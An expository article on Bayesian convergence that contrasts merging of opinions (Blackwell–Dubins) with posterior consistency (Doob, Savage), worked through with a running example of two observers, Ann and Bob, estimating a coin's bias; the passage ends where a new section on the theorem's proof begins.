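# Merging of Opinions and Learning the Truth: Agreeing About the Future Versus Converging on the Parameter

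## Two observers and one coin: the ideas the rest needs

Merging of opinions and learning the truth are two kinds of convergence. Opinions merge when people who start from different beliefs and see the same evidence end up giving the same probabilities to whatever happens next. A person learns the truth when her belief settles on the correct value of the unknown quantity that governs the evidence. Probability theorists, statisticians, economists and philosophers have studied both, partly because they bear on an old complaint against Bayesian reasoning, the practice of holding beliefs as probabilities and revising them by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. The complaint is that if people may start from any probabilities they like, nobody else has reason to care where they end up. Convergence seems to offer a good answer, but a few definitions and an example of two people observing a coin will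 show why neither kind guarantees the other.

### Ann, Bob and ten tosses

Ann and Bob watch the same coin being tossed. Neither knows its bias, the fixed probability that it lands heads. The bias is the parameter in this example, the unknown quantity that governs the tosses. Each observer has a prior, which is a belief about the parameter before any toss. After some tosses, the revised belief is called a posterior.

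Their priors come from the running example in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online economics lecture. Ann's is Beta(1, 8) and Bob's is Beta(8, 1). A Beta($a$, $b$) belief is a curve over the possible biases $p$ between 0 and 1, with height proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. Ann's curve is $8(1-p)^7$, which is highest at 0 and falls quickly, so she thinks the coin strongly favours tails. Bob's is the mirror image, $8p^7$.

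An observer's forecast is the probability they give to future tosses, averaged over their beliefs about the parameter. With a Beta($a$, $b$) belief, the forecast for heads on the next toss is $a/(a+b)$. Ann's first forecast is therefore 1/9, or about 0.11, and Bob's is 8/9, or about 0.89.

Suppose the coin lands heads 7 times in 10. By Bayes' rule, each observer multiplies the height of their curve at every $p$ by the probability of the record if $p$ were the bias, then rescales the curve so that the area under it is 1 again. A coin of bias $p$ produces any particular record with $k$ heads in $n$ tosses with probability $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$. Multiplying the Beta curve by this changes only the exponents, so the posterior is Beta($a+k$, $b+n-k$), with the heads added to the first number and the tails to the second. Ann moves to Beta(8, 11) and Bob to Beta(15, 4). Their forecasts for heads on the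 eleventh toss are 8/19, about 0.42, and 15/19, about 0.79.

Ann forecasts as if she had counted one head and eight tails before the first toss, and Bob as if he had counted eight heads and one tail. After ten real tosses, the data slightly outweigh those nine imaginary ones. The gap between the two forecasts after $n$ tosses is $7/(n+9)$ whatever the outcomes, so it shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

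Bob has predicted the tosses better so far, and the likelihood ratio measures how much better. It is how many times more probable the tosses seen so far are under one hypothesis or observer than under another. An observer's probability for the whole record is the product of the probabilities the observer gave, toss by toss, to what then happened. For any particular order of 7 heads and 3 tails, this is 1 in 43,758 for Ann and 1 in 1,530 for Bob, so the likelihood ratio is 28.6 in Bob's favour. Someone who trusted the two equally at the start should now trust Bob's starting belief 28.6 times as much as Ann's.

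If the share of heads settles at 65%, that ratio settles at $(0.65/0.35)^7$, or about 76, which is the height of Bob's prior curve divided by the height of Ann's at the bias 0.65. Much of the theory depends on the difference between this case and one with two people who are each *certain* of a different bias, where the ratio goes to infinity or to zero.

### Three questions about one coin

Ann and Bob could be asked about the coin in three ways:

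- What will the next toss be?
- What will the whole rest of the sequence be like? This covers the next toss, the next thousand, and also events that no finite stretch of tosses can decide, such as "heads come up 65% of the time in the long run".
- What is the parameter?

People who agree about the whole rest of the sequence agree about the next toss, since the next toss is part of the sequence. The reverse fails. Suppose one person is sure that a coin is fair, and another is sure that it has either two heads or two tails, with even odds between them. Both forecast heads with probability 1/2. Ask about two heads in a row, though, and they answer 1/4 and 1/2. Ask whether heads will come up half the time in the long run, and one is certain of it while the other rules it out. A forecast for one toss is an average, and very different beliefs can have the same average. (These two will part company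 after a single toss. Harder cases exist in which the forecasts keep getting closer and the disagreement about the long run never ends.)

Agreement about the whole sequence need not settle the parameter either. Suppose the parameter is the mint that made the coin, and two mints make coins with exactly the same bias. Ann thinks the coin came from one of them and Bob thinks it came from the other. They can assign the same probability to every event about the tosses and still disagree about the mint, because the tosses have the same probabilities whichever mint made the coin.

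More surprisingly, an observer can learn the parameter without learning to forecast the whole sequence. Suppose the true bias is 0.65. As tosses accumulate, Ann's posterior concentrates around 0.65, and in any ordinary sense she is learning the bias. But her belief is a smooth curve, which gives positive probability to intervals and none to any single point. So even after a billion tosses, she gives probability 0 to the event that heads come up exactly 65% of the time in the long run, and so does Bob. Someone who knew the bias would give that event probability 1. As QuantEcon shows, Ann's forecasts of the next toss approach this person's, but her forecasts of the entire future never do.

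### Three terms that carry the theorems

To compare two observers on the whole future takes a single number. The whole-future distance is the largest gap, over all events about the rest of the sequence, between the two observers' probabilities. After $n$ tosses $x_1, \dots, x_n$ it is

$$d_n = \sup_E \left| P_{\text{Ann}}(E \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) - P_{\text{Bob}}(E \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) \right|,$$

where $E$ ranges over every such event. Probability theorists call it the total variation distance. It is 0 when the observers agree about everything, and 1 when some event is certain for one of them and has probability 0 for the other.

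Before any toss, Ann gives probability 255/256 to the event that heads come up less than half the time in the long run, and Bob gives it 1/256. No event has a wider gap, so the whole-future distance is 254/256, or about 0.99. The gap is widest for a statement about long-run frequency because Ann and Bob disagree only about the bias, and the long-run frequency reveals the bias. In this model the whole-future distance therefore equals the distance between their posteriors, which makes it easy to calculate.

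| Tosses seen | Ann's forecast of heads | Bob's forecast of heads | Gap on the next toss | Whole-future distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| 10, with 7 heads | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| 600, with 386 heads | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.23 |

The last row shows a path that QuantEcon simulated from a coin of bias 0.65. After 600 tosses the observers differ by about one percentage point on the next toss, but they still differ by 23 points on some event. After 10 tosses, the event they disagree on most is that heads come up less than about 62% of the time in the long run. Ann gives it probability 0.96 and Bob gives it 0.05. Small differences about each toss add up over infinitely many tosses, and the whole-future distance reflects their combined effect.

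One observer's belief is absolutely continuous with respect to another's if he gives probability 0 to every event to which the other gives probability 0. This can hold in one direction and fail in the other. Suppose Carol thinks the bias is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1/2, and Dan thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Carol gives probability 0 to every event to which Dan gives probability 0, so her belief is absolutely continuous with respect to his. His is not absolutely continuous with respect to hers, because he gives probability 1/2 to heads coming up more than half the time in the long run, and she gives this probability 0. Between Ann and Bob the condition holds both ways, since both curves are above zero at every bias strictly between 0 and 1.

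The condition can fail even when both observers give every finite string of heads and tails a positive probability. This happens if one is certain that the bias is 0.30 and the other is certain that it is 0.75. Neither rules out any finite record, but for the infinite sequence each is certain of a long-run frequency that the other rules out. Their probabilities for the next toss always differ by 0.45, and their whole-future distance stays at 1.

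"Almost surely" means with probability 1 according to a stated probability law. For a fair coin, the share of heads almost surely tends to 1/2, although an endless run of heads is conceivable. We have to name the law because the same event can be almost sure under one law and have probability 0 under another. For example, the share of heads almost surely tends to 0.65 under the law of a coin with bias 0.65, but has probability 0 of doing so under Ann's belief.

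A theorem that holds almost surely by Ann's own belief applies to a coin whose bias is drawn at random from her prior. It need not apply to a particular coin of bias 0.65, because she assigns probability 0 to the set of all sequences with that long-run frequency. The simulated path in the table is such a case. The distance does go to 0 for that coin, but the proof needs a separate result about how posteriors become bell-shaped around the observed share of heads.

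### Where the subject came from

Joseph Doob, who developed the theory of martingales (random quantities whose expected next value is always their present value), lectured on its applications at a colloquium in Lyon in 1948, and the proceedings appeared in 1949. *Doob at Lyon* (Locker, 2009) recounts that part of the lecture dealt with "inverse probability", the older name for reasoning from data back to the parameter. Doob's theorem is that if nature draws the parameter from the observer's prior, and different values of it produce different patterns of data, then the posterior almost surely settles on the true value. The statistician C. R. Rao, who was in the audience, asked whether the method could do without a prior. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018), which fills in a proof that Doob had only outlined, notes that an observer who puts his whole prior on a single value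 satisfies the theorem but learns the truth only if that value is right.

The statistician Leonard Savage took up the question in response to the complaint about subjectivity, because he regarded a probability as a person's own degree of belief. In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), he considers a person with several rival hypotheses and a long run of observations that are independent and identically distributed under each hypothesis. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the true hypothesis and a rival is then a sum with one term for each observation, and each term is positive on average. For example, if a coin's true probability of heads is 0.7 and the rival hypothesis is 0.5, 7 heads in 10 tosses give a ratio of only 2.3, but 70 heads in 100 give about 3,700. Savage concluded that with enough relevant data the person is "almost certain to become highly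 convinced of the truth", and that the person can know this in advance.

He made two exceptions. If the person starts by giving the true hypothesis probability 0, no evidence will raise it, so the claim applies only to open-minded observers. And if two hypotheses give the observations the same probabilities, as with the two mints, the observations can't help the person choose between them.

In Savage's argument, people come to agree with one another because they all become convinced of the truth. Later writers treated agreement and certainty as separate questions. Schervish and Seidenfeld (1990), in *An Approach to Consensus and Certainty with Increasing Evidence*, set out to strengthen Savage's results and asked both when people's probabilities approach each other and when they approach certainty.

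In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins studied agreement on its own, comparing two observers' probabilities for the future without using a parameter. They proved that if one observer's belief is absolutely continuous with respect to the other's, the whole-future distance between them goes to 0, almost surely according to the first observer's belief. So if two people agree only about which events have positive probability, each is certain that after enough observations their opinions will become and stay close, on every event at once. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, describes the people who will come to agree as rational and "not too opinionated".

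They also credited Savage with the observation that, when both observers regard the tosses as independent given the bias, absolute continuity holds between their forecasts exactly when it holds between their priors. We can therefore check the condition for Ann and Bob by comparing their prior curves.

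## Merging: giving every future event the same probability

The theorem that Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 compares two probability laws for an endless sequence of tosses. Call them $P$ and $Q$. Either one can be an observer's belief, averaged over whatever the observer thinks about the coin, or it can be the law that really governs the tosses. After $n$ tosses, update both by Bayes' rule and let $d_n$ be the whole-future distance between them. Write $Q \ll P$ when $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$ (whatever $P$ rules out, $Q$ rules out too). The theorem is then one line:

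> If $Q \ll P$, then $d_n \to 0$ almost surely according to $Q$.

The theorem allows each toss to depend on the earlier ones in any way at all.

The condition runs in one direction, and so does the conclusion. Recall Carol, who spreads her belief evenly over biases from 0 to 1/2, and Dan, who spreads his from 0 to 1. Her posterior is always what remains of Dan's after deleting every bias above 1/2 and rescaling. Cutting a piece out of a belief in this way moves it by exactly the probability of the missing piece, so $d_n$ is Dan's current probability that the bias exceeds 1/2. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, it is 0.89. As QuantEcon shows, it goes to 0 if the bias is below 1/2 and to 1 if the bias is above. Carol is certain that they will merge, and Dan gives it even odds. (A later section returns to whose probability "almost surely" refers to.)

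The condition $Q \ll P$ is also close to necessary. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, prove that if $P$ gives every finite record a positive probability and merges with $Q$, then $Q \ll P$.

Blackwell and Dubins's two observers have different priors but must see the same tosses. Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem instead concerns people who share a prior but have different private information. If their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal.

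### Every event at once

Agreement is easy to reach for a single event fixed in advance. An observer's probability for the event tends to 1 if it happens and to 0 if it doesn't, almost surely under the observer's own law. When $Q \ll P$, this holds for both observers $Q$-almost surely, so their probabilities converge to the same limit.

But "heads on the next toss" is a different event every time. The two people who are certain of biases 0.30 and 0.75 agree about any particular toss, say the 500th, once they have seen it, but they never agree about the next one. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem rules this out because $d_n$ is the largest gap over all events at each stage. For Ann and Bob after 10 tosses, the event with the largest gap was "heads come up less than about 62% of the time in the long run". The 62% shifts with more tosses, and the theorem covers the new event too.

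Merging also covers events that no finite run of tosses can settle, such as "heads come up infinitely often". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) illustrates this with the standard induction puzzle of whether all ravens are black. However many black ravens we have seen, the next could be white. But if a learner's belief dominates the true law (the true law is absolutely continuous with respect to the belief), the learner's probability that all ravens are black approaches the probability under the true law.

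With coins, the hypothesis becomes "every toss lands heads". Erin is certain that the coin has two heads. Frank gives this probability 1/2 and spreads the other half evenly over all biases from 0 to 1. An even spread gives $n$ heads in a row probability $1/(n+1)$, so after $n$ heads Frank's probability that the coin has two heads is

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + \frac{1}{2(n+1)}} = \frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

After 10 heads this is 11/12, and after 100 it is 101/102. They disagree most about "heads forever", which Erin thinks is certain, so the whole-future distance is $1/(n+2)$. This goes to zero as $n$ grows, even though no finite run of heads proves the hypothesis.

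Merging here requires the lump of probability that Frank puts on the two-headed coin. If he had spread all of his belief evenly over the possible biases, he would give "heads forever" probability 0 after any number of heads, and his distance from Erin would stay at 1. QuantEcon gives the general rule for coins of unknown bias: an observer's belief dominates the law of a coin with a particular bias exactly when the observer's prior gives that exact bias positive probability.

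### The proof by likelihood ratio

Let $Q$ be Ann's belief and $P$ Bob's, and let

$$Z_n = \frac{Q(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(x_1,\dots,x_n)}$$

be the likelihood ratio after $n$ tosses, with Ann on top. It starts at 1. On the first toss Ann gives heads 1/9 and Bob gives heads 8/9, so the ratio drops to 1/8 after heads and rises to 8 after tails. By Bob's probabilities its expected value is $\frac{8}{9}\cdot\frac{1}{8} + \frac{1}{9}\cdot 8 = 1$, the same as before the toss. This holds at every toss, which makes the ratio a martingale from Bob's point of view.

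If $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$ ($Q \ll P$), this martingale converges to a limit $Z_\infty$, which depends on the complete infinite sequence and converts Bob's probabilities into Ann's. Her probability for any event is Bob's expectation of the variable that equals $Z_\infty$ on that event and 0 elsewhere. The current ratio $Z_n$ is Bob's expectation of $Z_\infty$ given the tosses so far. For Ann and Bob, $Z_\infty = ((1-\bar p)/\bar p)^7$, where $\bar p$ is the long-run share of heads.

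Ann gives probability 1 to the limit being finite and positive. Bob's average of $Z_\infty$ is 1, so he gives probability 0 to an infinite value, and by absolute continuity so does Ann. Her probability that the limit is zero is the integral of $Z_\infty$ under Bob's probability over the sequences where $Z_\infty$ is zero, which is zero.

Next comes a formula for the distance. After $n$ tosses, Ann's probability for each way the future could go is $Z_\infty/Z_n$ times Bob's. Where this factor is above 1 she gives more than he does, and where it is below 1 she gives less. Both beliefs total 1, so the excess equals the shortfall, and the largest gap on any one event is half of the two added together. So

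$$d_n = \frac{1}{2}\,E_P\!\left[\,\left|\frac{Z_\infty}{Z_n} - 1\right| \;\Big|\; x_1,\dots,x_n\right] = \frac{E_P\big[\,|Z_\infty - Z_n| \;\big|\; x_1,\dots,x_n\big]}{2Z_n}.$$

The numerator is how far Bob expects the ratio to move from its present value, and the denominator is twice that value. The denominator converges to a positive number, so the theorem follows if the numerator goes to 0.

This last step needs more argument. The ratio gets close to its final value on the sequence that actually occurs, but the numerator averages over all the futures that Bob thinks possible, and a rare future with an enormous ratio could keep the average up. We can cap $Z_\infty$ at some large number $M$ and treat the capped part and the excess separately. The capped part is never further than $M$ from its forecast, and for bounded quantities like this the expected error goes to 0 along with the error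 itself. In the limit, the excess adds at most twice the amount by which $Z_\infty$ exceeds $M$ on the actual sequence. Since $Z_\infty$ is finite there, this is zero when $M$ is large enough.

The formula is easy to check for Erin and Frank. With Erin's probability in the numerator, the ratio after $n$ heads is $2(n+1)/(n+2)$. It rises to 2 if the heads go on forever and drops to 0 at the first tail. Frank gives probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$ to a rise of $2/(n+2)$ and probability $1/(n+2)$ to a fall to 0, so the expected size of the change is $4(n+1)/(n+2)^2$. Dividing by twice the present ratio gives $1/(n+2)$, the same distance as before.

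The proof also shows why the theorem covers only the tosses. In the example of two mints that make identical coins, Ann gives the first mint probability 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.2. Neither rules out anything that the other allows, so their joint beliefs about mint and tosses are absolutely continuous with respect to each other. The ratio that converts Bob's joint belief into Ann's is $0.9/0.2 = 4.5$ at the first mint and $0.1/0.8 = 0.125$ at the second. But both observers give every record of tosses the same probability, so the likelihood ratio of the tosses is always 1 and never approaches 4.5 or 0.125. The step in which $Z_n$ converges to $Z_\infty$ requires $Z_\infty$ to depend on the tosses alone, whereas the joint ratio depends on the mint. So the hypothesis can hold for parameter and tosses jointly while the conclusion covers only the tosses, and Ann and Bob remain 0.7 apart on the mint.

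### A proof by betting

Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, found the likelihood-ratio proof elegant but unintuitive, and gave another that needs only a law of large numbers. In their proof, they turn lasting disagreement into a series of bets that both sides expect to win.

Suppose a man is certain that a coin's bias toward heads is 0.5 and a woman is certain that it is 0.6. On each toss, he pays her \$9 on heads and she pays him \$11 on tails. He expects to gain $0.5 \times 11 - 0.5 \times 9 = 1$ dollar per toss, and she expects to gain $0.6 \times 9 - 0.4 \times 11 = 1$ dollar. If they repeat the bet forever, then by the law of large numbers each is certain of winning a dollar per toss in the long run. The event "she wins a dollar per toss in the long run" therefore has probability 1 for her and 0 for him,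 so absolute continuity fails.

The general proof is by contradiction. Suppose $Q$ gives positive probability to $d_n$ not going to 0. Then, for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a positive probability under $Q$ that the observers differ by more than $\varepsilon$ about some event at infinitely many stages. Miller and Sanchirico show that these events can always be chosen so that finitely many tosses decide them. The observers bet on the first such event, wait until it is decided, then bet on the next. The stakes never exceed $2/\varepsilon$ and no two bets overlap, so a law of large numbers applies even though the bets are not independent. Each observer is then certain of winning on average if the disagreement lasts. $Q$ therefore gives positive probability to an event to which $P$ gives probability 0, contradicting $Q \ll P$.

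They built this proof partly to cast doubt on the theorem's relevance. A belief about an infinite sequence amounts to a next-toss probability for every possible finite record. If two people chose these probabilities separately, with no common idea of how the tosses work, nobody would expect their lists to start matching far out in the sequence. Bayes' rule can't make them match, because it only uses the probabilities already in each list. Most of the agreement must therefore already be contained in the assumption of absolute continuity, which requires that any long-run average with probability 1 under $P$ also have probability 1 under $Q$.

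This seems right, and it affects how we should interpret the theorem. Ann and Bob easily satisfy the condition because they already agree that the coin has a fixed bias and that the tosses are independent given that bias. They differ only in the probability density they give to the bias. For people who agree on less, the condition is a substantial assumption about their opinions, and calling them "open-minded" does not guarantee that they meet it.

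Vovk (2023), in *Convergence of opinions*, proves a similar result without starting from two fixed probability laws. At every step, two forecasters announce probabilities for the whole infinite future. Either their forecasts converge in whole-future distance, or at least one forecaster is discredited. In this game-theoretic approach, a forecaster is discredited, roughly, if someone betting at that forecaster's odds with limited money at risk becomes infinitely rich. The possibility of a discredited forecaster replaces the assumption of absolute continuity.

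### How long Ann and Bob take

For a coin with bias 0.65, QuantEcon calculated the exact average whole-future distance between Ann and Bob by summing over every possible number of heads. The right-hand column is the gap of $7/(n+9)$ between their forecasts for the next toss.

| Tosses | Average whole-future distance | Gap on the next toss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.519 | 0.064 |
| 500 | 0.255 | 0.014 |
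| 1,000 | 0.183 | 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 0.058 | 0.0007 |

Between 100 and 10,000 tosses, the next-toss gap shrinks by a factor of about 90 and the whole-future distance by a factor of 9. The whole-future distance equals the distance between the two posteriors, which depends on how far apart they are relative to their width. After $n$ tosses, each posterior is roughly a bell curve of width $\sqrt{0.65 \times 0.35/n}$, and their centres are $7/(n+9)$ apart. At 100 tosses the width is about 0.048 and the centres are 0.064 apart, so the curves only partly overlap. At 10,000 the width is 0.0048 and the separation 0.0007, so the curves nearly coincide. The separation falls like $1/n$ and the width like $1/\sqrt n$, so their ratio falls like $1/\sqrt n$. QuantEcon's approximation for the distance is $5.85/\sqrt n$.

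Two posteriors can concentrate around the same value without the opinions merging. If their centres had stayed one width apart as both curves narrowed, the whole-future distance would not have gone to 0.

Halving the whole-future distance takes four times as many tosses. By the approximation, getting it down to 0.01 takes about 340,000 tosses, while Ann and Bob need about 700 to get the next-toss gap below 0.01.

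Merging is slower for coins that very rarely land heads. QuantEcon also simulated 80 coins with biases drawn from Ann's prior, which favours low values. After 500 tosses the average distance was 0.489, and only 14% of the coins had a distance below 0.30. After 2,000 tosses the average was 0.299, and 68% of the coins were below 0.30. The five slowest coins all had biases below 0.004. A coin with a bias of 0.002 lands heads about 4 times in 2,000 tosses, and Bob began as if he had already seen 8 heads. After 4 heads in 2,000 tosses, he would forecast heads with probability 12/2,009, more than twice Ann's 5/2,009.

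### A coin with one fixed bias

The figures for a coin of bias 0.65 show merging, but Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not imply it, because Ann and Bob each give probability 0 to the set of sequences whose long-run share of heads is exactly 0.65. The theorem implies merging for nearly every bias, meaning that both priors give the set of exceptions probability 0, but it does not rule out 0.65 as an exception.

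If the tosses come from a coin with true bias $p$, and the prior curve is continuous and above zero at $p$, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem shows that the posterior approaches a bell curve centred on the observed share of heads, with variance $p(1-p)/n$. The whole-future type of distance between the posterior and the bell curve goes to 0. The bell curve doesn't depend on the prior, so Ann's and Bob's posteriors both get close to it and therefore to each other. Since their whole-future distance equals the distance between their posteriors, they merge.

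The Bernstein–von Mises theorem applies to one particular coin, but it needs a model with a smooth finite-dimensional parameter, so it wouldn't help two observers whose beliefs had no such structure. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem requires only absolute continuity, but it allows a set of exceptions that it doesn't describe.

Some recent work tries to describe the exceptions. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, characterise two standard definitions of a random sequence, Martin-Löf's and Schnorr's, in terms of merging along the sequence. They mostly work with weak merging, in which forecasts come together only for a fixed number of next tosses.

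### Late merging and temporary setbacks

The theorem sets no limit on how long merging can take. Suppose two observers think every toss is fair except the millionth, which one thinks will land heads with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Each gives positive probability to every event the other does, so the theorem applies. Their whole-future distance is 0.8 for the first 999,999 tosses and then drops to 0. The theorem still applies if the exceptional toss comes later. Merging happens as fast as the likelihood ratio settles, because Ann's average of $d_n$ is half of Bob's average of $|Z_\infty - Z_n|$. In this example the ratio stays at 1 until the millionth toss.

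The distance need not shrink steadily either, even on average. QuantEcon gives an example with five possible outcomes. $P$ gives each outcome probability 1/5, while $Q$ gives them 0, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5. Before any evidence, the distance is 0.2. The first observation reveals only whether the outcome is among the first two or the last three.

- If it is one of the first two, $P$ splits evenly between them, and $Q$ is certain that it is the second. The distance rises to 1/2.
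- If it is one of the last three, $P$ gives each 1/3 and $Q$ gives them 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The distance falls to 1/6.

Under $Q$, the first case has probability 0.2, so the expected distance is $0.2 \times \frac12 + 0.8 \times \frac16 = 0.233$. Under $P$, that case has probability 0.4 and the expected distance is 0.300. Both values are greater than the distance before the first shared observation. The second observation reveals the outcome, and the distance goes to 0.

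The rise happens because $P$ and $Q$ disagree sharply about how probable the first outcome is relative to the second. This comparison is a small part of their opinions at the start, but it is all that remains once the evidence rules out the other three outcomes. QuantEcon checked whether this can happen to Ann and Bob and found that it can't in the first 400 tosses, because after every possible record both expect the next toss to bring them closer. In real disagreements, a gap that widens after some shared evidence doesn't show that the two sides will fail to merge.

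### Beliefs that are only finitely additive

The proof relied on countable additivity, which means that if an event splits into an infinite list of separate cases, its probability is the sum of theirs. Finite additivity requires this only when the list is finite. A fair lottery over all the whole numbers satisfies finite additivity but not countable additivity, because every ticket has probability 0 and yet some ticket is certain to win.

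Savage derived probabilities from axioms about rational preferences between bets, and those axioms guarantee only finite additivity. Blackwell and Dubins's proof assumes countable additivity, so it doesn't apply to every observer who satisfies Savage's axioms.

Pomatto and colleagues construct such a case, which can be put roughly in terms of coins. Grace is certain that a coin is fair and always will be. Henry gives this probability 1/2, and gives the other 1/2 to the hypothesis that the coin is fair for some number of tosses and then lands tails forever. He has no idea when the change will come, and his belief about its date is the lottery over whole numbers, which gives every particular date probability 0. Henry gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability for Grace, so her belief is absolutely continuous with respect to his.

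Grace's and Henry's opinions never merge. After any number of tosses, Henry is certain that any change is still to come, because he gives total probability 0 to all the dates so far. Until the change, a coin that will freeze behaves exactly like one that won't, so every finite record has the same probability under both of his hypotheses, and he keeps giving each hypothesis probability 1/2. He therefore always gives probability 1/2 to heads coming up infinitely often, while Grace is certain of it.

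If Henry's belief were countably additive, his probabilities for the possible dates would have to add up to 1. He might give 1/2 to a change after the first toss, 1/4 to the second, 1/8 to the third and so on. Once he sees heads on the tenth toss, he can rule out every earlier date. The remaining dates had a combined probability of only 1/512 at the start, so his belief that the coin will freeze falls to 1/513. In the original version each date has probability 0, so ruling dates out never lowers his belief. The likelihood ratio between Grace and Henry stays at 1 and never approaches the value that would convert his belief into hers.

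Pomatto and colleagues also determine exactly which beliefs merge with every belief that is absolutely continuous with respect to them. With only finite additivity, absolute continuity needs a stricter definition, which is that $Q$'s probabilities for a sequence of events must go to 0 whenever $P$'s do. The beliefs that merge are those that can't be written as a mixture of two different beliefs that agree about every finite record. Henry's belief is such a mixture, since "fair forever" and "fair until some unknown date" agree about every finite record but disagree about the infinite sequence. Countable additivity guarantees merging but isn't necessary for it. For every countably additive belief, uncountably many others that are only finitely additive match it on all finite records and still merge.

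*Essays on Learning and Induction* shows that a belief merges (in probability) with every belief it dominates if and only if the observer expects to learn the truth about every event, meaning that his probability for the event approaches 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Both conditions hold exactly when we can approximate every event as closely as we like by events that finitely many tosses can decide. Under Henry's belief, we cannot approximate "heads come up infinitely often" in this way.

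The result has a practical use in testing people who claim to be experts. Pomatto and colleagues consider a test that an honest and informed expert will probably pass. If experts may announce any belief that satisfies Savage's axioms, someone who knows nothing can choose an announcement at random in a way that will probably pass too, however the tosses fall. If experts must announce beliefs with the merging property, there is a test that no such strategy can reliably pass. The test works because a belief with this property gives a low probability to any sufficiently long record, so the tester can fix one infinite sequence beforehand and reject each announced belief if the tosses follow that sequence for long enough. For every strategy an ignorant person might use, there is then some finite record on which he is certain to fail.

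How much this threatens merging depends on how seriously we take beliefs like Henry's. Someone who defends subjective probability with Savage's axioms, and then answers the complaint about subjectivity by appealing to merging, has a gap in their argument, because the axioms don't imply merging. They must add countable additivity, or at least the weaker condition that Pomatto and colleagues identify, and give a reason for it. But as *Essays on Learning and Induction* points out, proving that merely finitely additive beliefs exist requires some form of the axiom of choice, and the proofs don't produce an example that anyone could write down and use.

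## Learning the parameter: belief that settles on the true value

Unlike merging, which compares two observers' beliefs with each other, learning the parameter compares one observer's belief with the true value of the coin's parameter, $\theta_0$. An observer learns $\theta_0$ if her posterior probability for every neighbourhood of $\theta_0$ tends to 1, almost surely under the law of the tosses when $\theta_0$ is the true value. Statisticians call this posterior consistency at $\theta_0$.

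For a bias, a neighbourhood is an interval. Ann initially gives probability 0.0006 to biases between 0.60 and 0.70. After seeing 386 heads in 600 tosses of the coin with bias 0.65, she gives that interval a probability of about 0.96. The definition uses intervals because Ann always gives probability 0 to any single bias. When the parameter has only finitely many possible values, we can choose a neighbourhood that contains just one of them, so learning means that the probability of the true value itself tends to 1.

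### A coin with two possible biases

Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, starts from the simplest case. A coin lands heads with probability either $q$ or $1-q$, where $q$ is a known number above 1/2. The observer gives the heads-favouring bias $q$ a prior probability $\pi$. By Bayes' rule, each head multiplies the odds on that bias by $q/(1-q)$ and each tail divides them by the same number. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails,

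$$\text{posterior odds} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{h-t}.$$

Suppose $q = 0.6$ and an observer gives the heads-favouring bias a prior probability of 1%, which is odds of 1 to 99. The coin then lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses. Heads lead tails by 20, so the odds rise by a factor of $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,325, to about 34 to 1, which is a probability of 97%.

Only the lead of heads over tails matters. Getting 20 heads in a row would have moved the observer exactly as far, and so would 510 heads in 1,000 tosses. It doesn't matter that the last record looks like a fair coin's, because the observer ruled out a fair coin from the start and is only comparing 0.6 with 0.4.

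If the bias is 0.6, then by the law of large numbers the lead grows by about 0.2 per toss, so the odds grow without limit and the observer learns the bias. If it is 0.4, the odds shrink to zero in the same way. An observer who starts at 1% needs a lead of 23 to reach 99%, which takes 115 tosses on average if the bias is 0.6. An observer who starts at one in a million needs a lead of 46, or 230 tosses on average. A very low prior probability delays learning surprisingly little, as long as it isn't zero.

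A second person who starts at 50% multiplies their odds by the same factor at every toss as this observer does, so the second person's odds are always 99 times the observer's. After the 100 tosses, the second person's probability is 99.97% and the observer's is 97.1%. Their whole-future distance is the gap between these probabilities, about 0.03, because the coin's bias can be identified from the long-run share of heads. As the tosses continue, both probabilities go to 1, so both people learn the bias and their opinions merge.

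If $q$ were 1/2, every toss would leave the odds unchanged, so nobody could learn which value was true, just as nobody could tell which of two mints made a coin if their coins were identical.

### Doob's theorem

Doob's theorem extends the two-value result to almost any parameter, so long as the observations are independent repetitions that follow the same law given the parameter. Write $P_\theta$ for that law when the parameter is $\theta$. The main assumption is that the parameter is identifiable, meaning that different values of it give different laws: if $\theta \neq \theta'$ then $P_\theta \neq P_{\theta'}$. There are also technical conditions on the spaces involved, which hold for numbers, lists of numbers and most of the infinite-dimensional parameters that statisticians use. Miller gives the theorem in two parts:

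If the parameter is identifiable, the posterior is consistent at every value in some set of parameter values with prior probability 1. If the parameter is also drawn from the prior, the posterior mean of any function $g$ of the parameter almost surely converges to the true value of $g$, provided $g$ has a finite prior mean.

The theorem doesn't require smooth curves or a particular form of prior, but it can fail on a set of values to which the prior gives probability 0. The main drawback, described in *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025), is that the theorem doesn't identify these values or show how many there are.

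For Ann, we can check directly that there are none. After $n$ tosses with $k$ heads, her posterior mean is $(k+1)/(n+9)$, which tends to the true bias by the law of large numbers. Her posterior variance is at most $1/(4(n+10))$, which tends to 0. Her belief therefore concentrates around the true bias, so Ann learns every bias from 0 to 1.

### Why the theorem holds

*On Bayes Procedures* (Schwartz, 1965) separated the theorem into two steps. The first shows that the infinite sequence determines the parameter. The second shows that belief settles on the truth about anything the sequence determines.

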